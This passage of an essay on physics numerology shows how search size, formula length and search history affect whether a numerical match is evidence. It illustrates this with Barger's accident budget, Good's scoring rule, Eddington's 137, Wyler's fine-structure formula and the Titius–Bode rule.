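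The last layer is the choice of what to report. It hides the failures that a reader needs to interpret the successes, although it creates no new matches. A reader can often reconstruct the final formula space from the code and see the targets that the paper lists, but papers usually omit abandoned energy scales, earlier tolerances, runs that found nothing and targets that matched no formula. The history of attempts determines how often such a procedure will produce a match by chance, although some philosophers deny that this history affects the evidence.

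Choices inside a formula are especially easy to overlook. Baron (2026), in *A Compact Phenomenological Pattern in Fermion Mass Ratios and Mixing Parameters*, derives 13 quantities, including six mass ratios and the CKM phase, without adjusting any continuous number, but the construction contains many discrete choices. Some terms apply only to the lightest generation of particles, a factor of 1/8 appears for quarks but not for leptons, and one of the quark mixings has a phase of 90 degrees where the others have none. Ten yes-or-no choices of this kind would define 1,024 versions of the formula, and Baron does not say how many alternatives were tried.

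Baron's tolerance is also loose. The formula gives a muon-to-electron mass ratio of 201.25, 2.7% below the measured 206.77, although physicists know this ratio to better than one part in a million. Its top-to-charm quark mass ratio is 8% too low. Baron describes the mass ratios as a leading-order pattern and suggests that later corrections might close the gaps, but every correction would introduce more choices.

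### An accident budget

Barger counts part of the search. The paper proposes that the masses and mixings of quarks and leptons follow from powers of one number, ε = 14/75 (about 0.187), multiplied by a few fixed factors. Barger estimates how often formulas of this type match a number by chance, and calls this estimate an accident budget.

The budget begins with a dictionary of allowed formulas, which Barger says was declared in advance. For mass ratios, the dictionary contains every whole and half power of ε, multiplied by 1/2, 1/√2, 1, √2 or 2. Barger then draws random numbers and counts how many fall within half a standard deviation of an entry. The middle column of the table gives the results, and the last column is calculated with the formula for independent attempts.

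| Precision of the measurement | Chance of a match within half a standard deviation | Chance of at least one match in 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1% | 6% | 71% |
| 3% | 18% | 98% |

The expected-match formula gives the same coverage. Neighbouring half powers of ε are 0.84 natural-log units apart, and each has five multipliers, so the dictionary has about six entries per unit. At 1% precision, a window of half a standard deviation on either side is 0.01 wide and contains 0.06 entries on average. The chance that 20 independent comparisons all miss is 0.94²⁰, or 29%, so the chance of at least one match is 71%.

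Barger therefore gives little weight to any single match at percent precision, and lists some matches that contradict the theory. For instance, one CKM entry is within 0.9% of the ratio of the charm quark's mass to the top quark's, but the theory predicts a difference of about 1%.

Half a standard deviation is a strict threshold for a match, since a correct formula would fail it about 62% of the time. Barger uses one full standard deviation when applying the budget to the paper's own formulas. This doubles the coverage at 1% precision to 12% and raises the chance of a match in 20 comparisons to 92%.

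The figures in the table also apply only to mass ratios. For quark mixing strengths, the declared dictionary allows steps of one-eighteenth of a power of ε, which makes it nine times as dense. At 1% precision, about 54% of random values would fall within half a standard deviation of an entry. Barger tested this denser dictionary on nine neutrino mixing strengths that, according to the theory, should not follow the pattern. The median distance to the nearest entry was 0.49%, close to the 0.46% expected for random numbers.

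The paper's main evidence is a group of four relations, each measured to better than 1%. Their coverages on the mass dictionary are 0.2%, 6%, 8% and 5%, and their product is about 1 in 2 million. Barger offers this product as the scale of the coincidence, not as a measure of significance.

Even so, the product is too small, because two of the four formulas are not in that dictionary. The formula for the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field uses the factor 1/√1.0685, and the one for the charged leptons uses the fourth power of 2 × 1.0697. A second dictionary in the paper includes more of the factors that the theory uses, with 168 multipliers for each half power of ε instead of five. With this dictionary, the four coverages are 8%, 87%, 96% and 79%, and their product is about 5%. A calculation more lenient to the theory uses the small dictionary for the two formulas in it and the large one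 for the other two, which gives about 1 in 3,300. Both results are still too favourable to the theory, because the lepton formula is missing even from the large dictionary.

The budget also doesn't account for how the targets were chosen. Barger writes that the number of ratios examined before singling out these four "is not assessed here". That number could matter a great deal. For example, one of the four targets is the square of a CKM entry multiplied by the muon-to-electron mass ratio. Multiplying the nine squared CKM entries by each of the 36 mass ratios would give 324 targets of this type, and at 8% coverage about 26 of them would match by chance.

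The budget also omits the choice of ε. Barger fixed its value from the charged lepton masses and then built the dictionary from it. The budget measures how often random numbers match powers of 14/75, but it does not account for other bases that might have fitted those masses with different exponents or multipliers.

A separate test estimates how often chance would produce the pattern that led to the theory. Barger compares how ratios between particle types change from one generation to the next, and finds that the first logarithmic step is about twice the size of the second. The measured ratios of the steps are 1.987 ± 0.040 in one comparison and −2.066 ± 0.024 in the other. In 400,000 trials that multiplied each mass by a random factor between 0.70 and 1.42, both ratios came as close to 2 and −2 as the measured ones in only 0.14% of cases. Barger acknowledges that 1, 3/2 or 3 might also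 have looked like a pattern, and that this raises the chance of a coincidence by a factor of a few. The second ratio is more than 2.5 standard deviations from −2, so a searcher who had set a tolerance of 2σ in advance would have rejected the simple pattern. The finished theory predicts −2.057, which fits well, but the prediction uses a correction factor that Barger identified from the same data.

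## Formula length, and whether the search history counts as evidence

Correcting for the number of attempts requires a record of them, and many published formulas come without one. Judging a match by description length requires only the formula and the target. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a formula and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. A formula is credible only if stating it takes fewer bits than stating the digits it accounts for.

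### A worked example in bits

Picking one item from a list of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a sender in 1951 wants to tell a receiver the proton-to-electron mass ratio to one decimal place, and both know it lies between 1,000 and 10,000. There are 90,000 such numbers, so sending the digits 1836.1 takes 16.5 bits. The sender could instead name Lenz's formula, 6π⁵. The formulas that Amir and colleagues listed produce about 1,100 different numbers in this range, so picking one of them takes 10.1 bits, which is 6.4 fewer than sending the digits.

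This is equivalent to the earlier coverage figure, since 2^−6.4 is about 1.2%. Each additional bit saved halves the expected number of chance matches.

Describing the CKM phase as π − 2 saves only about 0.03 bits over stating its measured value. At the phase's precision of 2.3%, a measurement could distinguish about 152 values between 0.1 and 100, so stating one of them takes 7.25 bits. Picking one of the 149 distinct values in the small formula space takes 7.22 bits.

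The sender must also correct the formula's error. Stating the present value of the mass ratio to full precision takes about 38 bits. Lenz's formula misses this value by about a million standard deviations, so the correction would take roughly 21 bits. Including the formula itself, the total is 31 bits, which is still less than 38, although the sender would need a few more bits to tell the receiver how long the correction is. So 6π⁵ has some use as an abbreviation. It fails as an exact law, because measurement error would then have to explain the whole miss. Under that assumption, a miss of s standard deviations adds s²/2 nats to the message (a nat is 1.44 bits), which for Lenz's formula is about 840 billion bits.

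### Scoring every formula in a space

Symbolic regression programs can use the same principle to choose among formulas that fit a set of data points. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a program that generates every function up to a maximum size from a chosen list of operators. It ranks them by

L = −log ℒ + k log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θᵢ|) − (p/2) log 3

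The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats, and the lowest score is best. Its terms are:

- −log ℒ is the cost of the misfit. ℒ is the probability of the data when the formula's adjustable parameters have their best-fitting values.
- k log n is the cost of the formula's structure. A formula with k symbols, drawn from n different ones, is one of nᵏ possible arrangements.
- log cⱼ is the cost of each whole number that appears when the program simplifies the formula.
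- The remaining terms are the cost of the p adjustable parameters θᵢ. Iᵢᵢ measures how quickly the fit worsens as a parameter moves away from its best value, so a finely tuned parameter costs more. The log 3 comes from combining the rule for rounding each parameter with the cost of stating its sign.

A formula such as π − 2 has no adjustable parameters, so it pays only for its misfit, its structure and its whole numbers.

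By Bayes' theorem, a formula's posterior probability (its probability given the data) is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Desmond shows that the score L is effectively the negative logarithm of this posterior if the prior falls with length as e^(−k log n) and includes a similar penalty for whole numbers. Under that prior, a formula that scores 7 nats lower than another is about 1,100 times as probable.

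Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) point out in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that leaving out the prior amounts to choosing one that treats all formulas as equally plausible. Since there are exponentially more long formulas than short ones, nearly all the probability then goes to the long ones. With enough data points, the prior stops mattering because the evidence from the fit keeps growing while the prior stays the same. A single constant provides only one data point, so the prior remains important unless experimenters can measure many more digits.

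Older programs use ad hoc scores. They measure a formula's complexity by its number of symbols or the depth of its tree, plot complexity against error, and keep the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. The user then picks one, often at the "elbow" where extra complexity stops reducing the error much. Desmond objects that this procedure doesn't determine how much an extra symbol should improve accuracy to justify including it. In a test by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, a program of this type, PySR, recovered a straight line from data with little noise but badly overfitted when the noise was high. Their Bayesian program sometimes chose too simple a formula for the noisy data, but this hardly affected its predictions.

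One of Desmond's tests shows how matching fitted constants to known ones can reveal a real law. Given 100,000 points from an unnamed function, the exhaustive program returned θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These are very close to 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the constants of the standard bell curve. When Desmond inserted the exact values, the mean squared error fell to 3 × 10⁻³³, which is zero to within the computer's precision. Only one of five other programs found the bell curve, and its formula was longer.

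However, the shortest description is not always the true law. Using 32 measurements of how fast the universe expanded at different times, the program found 38 functions that scored better than the standard cosmological equation. The best one beat it by 7.12 nats, or odds of 1,240 to 1. Desmond does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong, since the winning function is simpler and behaves almost identically over the range of the data, so more data might reverse the result. In a study of galaxies, most of the best-scoring functions lacked a feature that one theory of gravity predicts, but this also happened with artificial data generated from that theory.

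### Criteria for recognising a constant

The statistician I. J. Good, in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, applied similar reasoning to single constants. Good asks whether a formula agreed with experiment at publication, whether it still does, and whether the agreement has since improved or worsened. He also considers the number of correct digits, the formula's simplicity and prior probability, whether it is likely to survive future experiments, and whether it belongs to a family of similar formulas that also work.

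Good's score is the number of correct decimal digits minus the formula's complexity, which is the negative base-10 logarithm of its prior probability. To estimate that probability, Good counted the numbers and operations in two physics articles and ranked them, largely by judgement. The item of rank r has probability 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)), so the number 2, ranked first, has probability 1/3, and the number 3, ranked second, has probability 1/6.

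For 6π⁵, the probabilities are 1/28 for 6, 1/55 for π, 1/36 for raising to a power and 1/105 for 5. Their product is about 1 in 5.8 million. Good doubles it because the factors could come in either order, and halves it for each of the three numbers because each could have appeared as its reciprocal. He then multiplies by 3,672 to allow for the searcher's rough knowledge of the target's size. The result is about 1 in 6,300, a complexity of 3.8 digits. The formula is correct to 4.7 digits, 0.9 more than its complexity, so its score is +0.9.

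Good scored seven formulas for this mass ratio. Only Lenz's scored above zero, and the others ranged from −0.3 to −4.8. Good judged that Lenz's formula had been "better than an evens bet" when it appeared, but measurements had since shown that it was not exact, so a positive score does not prove that a formula is a true law.

The score also gives a reason to distrust small adjustments. The physicist Brandon Carter (1967) warned in *The Significance of Numerical Coincidences in Nature* that inserting a factor such as π/2 can make a rough coincidence look precise. In Good's ranking, π and 2 together have a probability of 1 in 165, so the factor would have to improve the match by at least 2.2 digits to offset that improbability.

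Odrzywolek proposes three criteria that a program can apply automatically. The first is the sudden drop in error described earlier. The second is the probability that none of the formulas tried so far would match by luck, multiplied by the probability of a measurement error as large as the candidate formula's distance from the target. This product is low for a simple formula that lies several standard deviations from the target, because such an error is improbable. It is also low for a close match found only after billions of tries, because by then a lucky match is almost certain, so the best candidate lies between these extremes.

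The third criterion is a compression ratio: the number of correct digits divided by the number of digits needed to write the formula as a sequence of calculator keys. On a ten-key calculator, each key counts as one digit. When Odrzywolek's program searched for √2 raised to the power √3, or 1.82263…, none of its approximations had a ratio above 0.6 before it reached the exact formula, which matched 19 digits with nine keys, a ratio of 2.1. On the same calculator, π − 2 takes five keys and matches only 1.6 digits of the CKM phase, a ratio of 0.3. The logarithm of π takes two keys and has a ratio of 0.8. Both ratios are below 1, so neither formula compresses the measurement.

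### The choice of language

All these scores depend on which constants and operations have short descriptions. For example, tan x and sin x / cos x are the same function. Desmond's score assigns 2 log 2 nats to the first form, which has two symbols, and 5 log 4 nats to the second, which has five symbols, four of them different. The prior probability of the function is therefore 256 times as high if the searcher's list of operators includes the tangent.

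The table gives the cost of stating 6π⁵ in five languages.

| Language | Bits needed to state 6π⁵ |
|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues' formulas, distinct values from 1,000 to 10,000 only | 10 |
| Good's ranking | 13 |
| Amir and colleagues' formulas, all 134,456 expressions | 17 |
| Odrzywolek's 36-key calculator (5 keys) | 26 |
| Odrzywolek's 10-key calculator (13 keys) | 43 |

Writing the digits 1836.1 takes 16.5 bits, so the formula is shorter than the digits in the first two languages and much longer on the two calculators. In the middle language they are nearly the same length, because the formula in the last three languages also conveys the rough size of the number, which would add a few bits to the digits. The formula is longest on the ten-key calculator, which has no keys for 5 and 6, so the user must build both from 2 and ½.

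The formula lengths differ by 33 bits, or about ten decimal digits. A formula that went on to match ten more digits would therefore pass in any of these languages. For a constant known to only a few digits, such as the CKM phase, the choice of language can decide whether a formula passes.

A searcher can also choose the mathematical language after seeing the matches, as Good's own proposal shows. Good noticed that the difference between the neutron and proton masses, divided by the proton mass, is about 0.18889 times a slightly modified fine-structure constant. The obvious fraction for 0.18889 is 17/90, but a test of how close the number lies to a simple fraction gave an unimpressive p-value of 8% to 10%. Good therefore wrote the fraction as 136/720, because 720 is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 136 was prominent in a theory by the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Good's ranking puts 720 in 22nd place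 and 136 in 34th, although neither appeared in the two sampled articles, while 56, which appeared 20 times, is only 43rd. Good says that the ranking is subjective and depends on the mathematical language that seems appropriate.

Desmond faced a similar choice in a study of cosmic inflation, a brief period of rapid expansion in the early universe. The data consisted of two measured numbers and an upper limit on a third. The best-scoring function for the energy that drove the expansion was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond considered unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. When Desmond replaced the prior with one learned from published theories of inflation, more familiar functions scored best. Physical knowledge is a legitimate reason to prefer some formulas, but this prior also favours whatever theorists have already proposed. Even with the new prior, the top function depended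 on which of two operator lists the program used.

One remedy is to subtract from the saving the number of bits needed to name the chosen language. If a searcher tries m languages and keeps the most favourable, naming it takes log₂ m bits. Lenz's saving of 6.4 bits would disappear after about 80 languages.

### The argument that search history is irrelevant

Suppose that two agents report the same formula, which matches a constant to six digits. One derived it at the first attempt, and the other selected it from a billion candidates. A simple argument concludes that the two reports deserve equal belief:

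1. The support for a formula depends only on the formula and the data.
2. The number of attempts is part of neither.
3. The trials factor should therefore be ignored.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews a closely related and long-running debate about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicts it than when the theory accommodates it. A theory predicts evidence if its author did not use that evidence to construct it, and accommodates evidence if the author did. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that successful prediction has any special value of its own. In Keynes's view, a hypothesis proposed before its evidence is usually more credible than one built only to fit, because there was usually some other reason to propose it.

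Keynes's point leads to the first reply, that we can accept both premises without losing the correction, because spreading the prior probability over many formulas has the same effect as a trials factor. Suppose there is a 50% prior probability that one of the billion formulas is exact, and no reason to favour any of them, so each has a prior probability of 1 in 2 billion. If each false formula has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, about 1,000 will match by luck. A match multiplies a formula's odds against there being no law by a million, but this raises its probability only to about 1 in 2,000. In general, the odds of a given matching formula against no law are the prior odds that the space contains a law, divided by λ, the expected number of chance matches.

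This penalty depends on the size of the formula space, not on how many formulas the agent tried. The second agent's formula would be no more credible if the agent had found it on its tenth attempt. The first agent's formula is more credible only if the derivation gives a reason to favour it. If that reason raises the prior probability to 1%, the match makes the formula almost certain. Anyone who accepts the derivation should then believe the second agent's formula just as strongly, because it is the same formula.

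A program that tries every sequence of keys on an n-key calculator, shortest first, will have tried roughly nᴷ sequences by the time it reaches a formula K keys long. Odrzywolek's second criterion counts earlier attempts, so in such a search it mainly measures the formula's length. This does not hold when a program searches in some other order.

### When the history is itself evidence

The second reply challenges the second premise by arguing that the way an agent arrived at its report can be part of the data. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, illustrates this with 100 coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 prove correct. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet people give the last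 prediction a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second. The probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is about 1 in 10³⁰, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

The same calculation distinguishes the two agents if a reader cannot check the derivation. Suppose the reader gives each agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a reliable method, and the first agent did not know the measured value. An unreliable method would have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of matching on the first attempt, so the match raises the odds of reliability to about 1,000 to 1. The second agent would almost certainly have found a match whether or not its method was reliable, so its odds stay at about 1 to 1,000.

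Maher also shows that the history stops mattering when the reader already knows that a method is perfectly reliable or no better than chance, because success then provides no further information about the method. A reader who has the complete code of an exhaustive search is close to the second case, whereas the history is most informative to a reader who can't see the method.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marc Lange's version of the coin example, in which the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the two people's next predictions almost equally, because everyone expects the pattern to continue. Description length explains this, because an alternating sequence takes only a few bits to state, so even someone who has already seen the tosses has strong evidence for the pattern. A random-looking sequence takes about 99 bits to state, as many as the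 tosses themselves, so having seen the results is no reason to trust the next prediction.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reach a similar conclusion about curve fitting. If two scientists propose the same theory, or theories whose fit and simplicity a reader can compare directly, it does not matter which scientist predicted the data and which built a theory to fit the data. If the reader cannot see the theories or how the scientists built them, successful prediction is useful evidence against overfitting. Peter Lipton argues that scientists who know the answer may adjust a theory to reach it and sincerely overestimate how natural the result is.

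Good suspected such an adjustment in a formula by A. F. Parker-Rhodes, which matched the proton-to-electron mass ratio to 6.2 digits and came with an elaborate theoretical argument. The measured ratio divided by 137π was very close to 1715/402, a fraction anyone could find by a standard method. Good conjectured that Parker-Rhodes might have started from this fraction and built the argument around it, but Parker-Rhodes had died and could not confirm or deny this. Good gave the formula a complexity of 11.0 digits, and so a score of −4.8. He wrote that the argument would have been far more convincing if Parker-Rhodes had not known the measured value.

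Constructing a hypothesis from data is sometimes legitimate. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' results. The average fits the data by construction, but a wrong average could hardly fit them. Mayo judges a test by how likely a hypothesis would be to pass it if the hypothesis were false. A search of a billion formulas is almost certain to find a six-digit match even when no law exists, so finding one does not test whether there is a law.

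John Worrall distinguishes evidence used to fix a free parameter from evidence that follows from a theory's core. If light is a wave, the light and dark bands in an optical experiment can be used to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, but that calculation does not show that light is a wave. Likewise, Barger fixed ε from the charged lepton masses, so their agreement with it cannot also support the theory, although other relations could. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues against Maher that the order in which theory and evidence appear has no scientific significance of its own. An agent could thus know a constant's value and still count it as evidence, provided the derivation did not need that value.

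### Where Bayesian and frequentist answers agree and differ

For searches over a range, the two approaches give nearly the same correction. Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, derive the trials factor from a Bayesian calculation. A hypothesis that predicts a particle of unknown mass must spread its prior probability over the whole search range Δ. If the data locate the excess with an uncertainty σ, only a fraction √(2π)σ/Δ of that probability remains useful. The evidence for a particle is therefore e^(Z²/2) divided by

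N = Δ / (√(2π)σ)

where Z is the local significance in standard deviations. For a range of 500 GeV and an uncertainty of 2 GeV, N is about 100. A 5σ excess would favour a particle of known mass and signal strength by about 270,000 to 1, but an unknown mass reduces this to 2,700 to 1.

Bayer and Seljak use the same N as the trials factor. The global p-value then follows from the earlier formula for chance matches, with λ equal to N times the local p-value. Grosso and colleagues explain that a Bayesian accounts for the search at the start, in the prior, while a frequentist does so at the end, in the distribution of the largest chance excess. In both cases the size of the correction depends on how many possibilities can be distinguished using the data.

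The Bonferroni and Bayesian answers differ when some formulas are more plausible than others. The Bonferroni bound multiplies every p-value by the same number of attempts, so a formula with a good derivation is penalized as much as an arbitrary one from the same search. A Bayesian gives the derived formula a larger prior probability, and adding a million implausible formulas to the search hardly changes its posterior probability. This is an advantage only if the match doesn't influence the choice of prior. A searcher who decides that a formula is natural after seeing it match has removed the penalty without justification.

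Frequentists and Bayesians can also disagree about whether a formula fits a measurement. A formula that misses by three standard deviations has a p-value of about 1 in 370, and many frequentists would reject it. Good's rule of thumb measures the evidence for a formula, before accounting for its prior probability, as the number of correct digits minus 0.217(s² − 1), where s is the miss in standard deviations. With 4.7 correct digits and a miss of three standard deviations, the result is +3.0, or about 900 to 1 in the formula's favour. The evidence favours the formula because, although such a miss is unlikely if the formula is exact, an unrelated number would be even less likely to fall so close.

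That comparison depends on where an unrelated number might have fallen. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 10⁴⁰ is ten times as long as the range from 1 to 10⁴, so a Bayesian who assumes the wider range for a mass ratio with no law behind it gives a matching formula ten times as much credit. This is a form of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a sufficiently vague alternative makes an exact hypothesis look good whatever the data. In particle searches, the exact hypothesis is that no particle exists, and a vague prior for the signal's strength favours that hypothesis. Bayer and Seljak avoid this by matching the width of the prior to the observed signal, although they acknowledge that a strict Bayesian could object to a prior that depends on the data.

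Frequentists and Bayesians can disagree about the two agents even when they use the same formula space. A frequentist evaluates the procedure each agent followed, so the p-value is one in a million for a formula fixed in advance and near 100% for the best of a billion formulas. A Bayesian who knows the target, the formula and every reason for believing it reaches the same conclusion for both agents, but few readers know all of that. If an agent reports only its successful match, a Bayesian also needs to know how the agent chose what to report.

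## What happened to famous numerical formulas in physics

Later measurements have shown whether many well-known formulas in physics hold, so we can use those formulas to test the methods described so far. Several formulas that failed were short, matched the data closely and came with a published derivation. Those that lasted usually predicted something their authors did not know, but some formulas failed even after making one good prediction.

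### Eddington's 136 and 137

Physicists now measure the inverse of the fine-structure constant α as 137.035999177, with an uncertainty of 0.000000021. In 1929 the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that this inverse must be a whole number:

1/α = 16 + (16 × 15)/2 = 136

The sum, 136, equals the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table. Eddington reached it from Paul Dirac's new equation for the electron and an unorthodox reading of the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from sharing the same state. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) describes his response when experiments kept giving about 137. He first wrote, "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory." He then decided that he had left out one unit, which he attributed to identical particles being impossible to tell apart. He insisted on exactly 137 for the rest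 of his life.

Eddington's argument could produce either 136 or 137, so it adds little to the observation that the inverse fine-structure constant is close to a whole number. That observation is weak evidence, because a number picked at random has a 7% chance of being within 0.036 of a whole number. Better measurements also moved away from Eddington's value. The measured value was 137.009 in the 1940s, and today's is about 1.7 million standard deviations from 137. Durham (2006), in *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, examined the final version of the theory and concluded that Eddington assumed the constant as a first principle instead of deriving it.

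Eddington calculated many other constants, and the results looked impressive. Kragh lists ten of them beside the values observed in the 1940s. For the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, Eddington obtained 572 kilometres per second per megaparsec, within about 2% of the observed 560. Astronomers now put the rate near 70, so his theory had matched a measurement that was about eight times too high. For the proton-to-electron mass ratio, he first obtained 1847.6, from the two solutions of a quadratic equation, and later 1836.34. The observed value was then 1836.27 and is now 1836.15. Such agreement with mistaken or provisional data suggests that Eddington was steering his calculations towards known answers, perhaps without realizing it.

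Few specialists accepted the derivations. Wolfgang Pauli called the ideas "complete nonsense" in a 1929 letter, and in 1942 Dirac and two colleagues objected that Eddington used concepts that do not belong in quantum mechanics. Erwin Schrödinger supported the theory for a time but later admitted he could not understand an important part of it. The derivations therefore gave other physicists no independent reason to expect 137.

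Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler made the same criticism with a joke. In January 1931 the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* printed their short paper on the temperature of absolute zero, and Appell (2012), in *making fun of arthur eddington*, reproduces it in English. The argument runs as follows:

1. According to Eddington, each electron has 1/α degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).
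2. A proton has the same number, because Dirac had described it as a hole in a sea of electrons.
3. At absolute zero all this motion stops, except for the electron's orbit, which keeps one degree of freedom.
4. Cooling a substance to absolute zero therefore means removing 2/α − 1 degrees.
5. Absolute zero is −273 degrees, so 1/α is 137.

The parody treats degrees of freedom as degrees of temperature. Scott (2021) discusses such jokes in *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* under the heading "Conflating degrees with degrees". The result also depends on using Celsius, since the same argument in Fahrenheit gives 230. With the more accurate −273.15 °C for absolute zero, it gives 137.075, which misses today's value by 0.039. Eddington's serious theory gave 137, which is only slightly closer, with an error of 0.036. The journal's editor later explained that the authors had meant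 to mock papers "based on spurious numerical arguments".

### Wyler's formula and the computer searches of 1971

In 1969 the mathematician Armand Wyler published a formula that matched the fine-structure constant far more closely:

α = (9/(8π⁴)) × (π⁵/(2⁴ × 5!))^(1/4)

Here 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The formula gives 137.036082 for the inverse, and the best measurement at the time was 137.03602 ± 0.00021. The difference was about half a part per million, or a third of a standard deviation.

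*A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* (*Physics Today*, 1971) explains that Wyler derived his formula from a ratio of volumes in a seven-dimensional group, rather than simply trying combinations of numbers. A group is a mathematical description of symmetries, and this one extends the group that describes the symmetries of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Many theorists found the connection with physics hard to understand, but one thought the theory might be right because playing with numbers would be very unlikely to produce such good agreement.

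Three months later, Roskies tested that claim in a letter to the same magazine, *A new pastime-calculating alpha to one part in a million*. The letter described a program that multiplied powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, with exponents between −5 and 5 that could be whole numbers, halves, thirds or quarters. Wyler's formula has this form, since its inverse equals 2^(19/4) × 3^(−7/4) × 5^(1/4) × π^(11/4). In less than 30 seconds, the program found five other products within one standard deviation of the latest measurement, 137.03611 ± 0.00021.

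The table compares two of those products with Wyler's formula, Eddington's whole number, and a sum that another reader, E. D. Reilly, had presented at a conference that January. Differences are in parts per million. The 1971 measurement had an uncertainty of 1.5 parts per million.

| Formula for 1/α | Value | Difference from the 1971 measurement | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
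| Eddington: 137 | 137 | 264 | 263 |
| Wyler | 137.036082 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Roskies: 2^(2/3) × 3^(7/3) × 5^(11/3) × π^(−7/2) | 137.036120 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Roskies: 2^(5/3) × 3^(−8/3) × 5^(5/2) × π^(7/3) | 137.036007 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Reilly: 4π³ + π² + π | 137.036304 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

One of the products the computer found was closer than Wyler's formula to the 1971 measurement, and another is about eleven times closer than Wyler's to today's value. Nobody has suggested a physical reason for either product. Current measurements rule out all five formulas as exact laws. Wyler's formula was already off by about 15 standard deviations in 1986, when physicists revised the recommended constants, and it is now off by about 4,000. The closest product is off by about 350.

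Theorists should not have been surprised, because the expected-match formula makes a match likely. Each of the four numbers has 61 allowed exponents, which gives 61⁴, or about 13.8 million, products. Their values form a rough bell shape on a logarithmic scale, with about 620,000 products per unit near 137. A window of one standard deviation on either side of the measurement is about three millionths of a unit wide, so λ is about 1.9. The program found six matches, including Wyler's, which is more than the estimate, perhaps because products of the same four numbers are not independent.

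Asher Peres reached a similar conclusion in another letter on the same page, using geometry. Wyler's formula is the fourth root of a product of whole-number powers, so its four exponents, 19, −7, 1 and 11, can serve as coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. All the points that match α to within 1.5 parts per million lie in a very thin slab. Peres calculated that this slab should contain on average one point within a distance of about 35 from the centre, and Wyler's point is 23 from it. Because the slab is so thin, the expected number of matches grows as the cube of the distance, which gives about (23/35)³, or 0.28, out to Wyler's point.

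Wyler replied that his formula, unlike the others, came from a theory related to the physical world. In principle this is a good defence, because a convincing derivation would raise the formula's prior probability. But Wyler could not explain to other physicists why a ratio of volumes should equal the strength of a force. His second paper applied similar mathematics to the proton-to-electron mass ratio and obtained 6π⁵, which Lenz had already proposed without any theory.

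Wyler's formula seemed to pass a test on new data, but Wyler may have already known the newer value when his paper appeared. The 1969 paper compared the formula with an older value, 137.039, which differed from the formula's result by 21 parts per million. A more recent measurement was about 45 times closer to the formula's result, but physicists had published it in July 1969, three months before Wyler's paper appeared.

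### The spacing of the planets

The Titius–Bode rule gives the distances of the planets from the Sun. Johann Titius stated it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it widely known a few years later. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception, because its distance is 0.4 with nothing added.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Known when Titius wrote? |
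|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Yes |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | No, discovered in 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | Yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | No, discovered in 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | No, discovered in 1846 |

The Titius–Bode rule matched the distances of the six known planets from the Sun to within about 5%, which is not remarkable for a rule with an adjustable start, an adjustable step and a special case for Mercury. The discovery of Uranus within about 2% of the next predicted distance was better evidence. Each of the earlier planets after Mercury was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before. If Uranus was equally likely to lie anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a match that close was roughly 1 in 20.

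The discovery of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, supported the Titius-Bode rule less than it seemed to. The midpoint between Mars and Jupiter on a logarithmic scale is 2.82 AU, so guessing that a missing planet lay halfway across the gap would have been nearly as accurate. The rule's predicted distance for Neptune, discovered later, was 29% too large. Pluto, at 39.5 AU, is close to where the rule puts Neptune, but giving Pluto that position leaves out Neptune, which is much larger.

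Good argued in 1969 that the evidence favoured Bode's law over chance. Bradley Efron, using the same planets, objected in 1971 that the strength of that evidence depends on what planetary distances would look like without the law. If the gaps between orbits tend to widen with distance from the Sun anyway, a doubling sequence will fit fairly well whether or not it reflects a law, and most of the evidence disappears.

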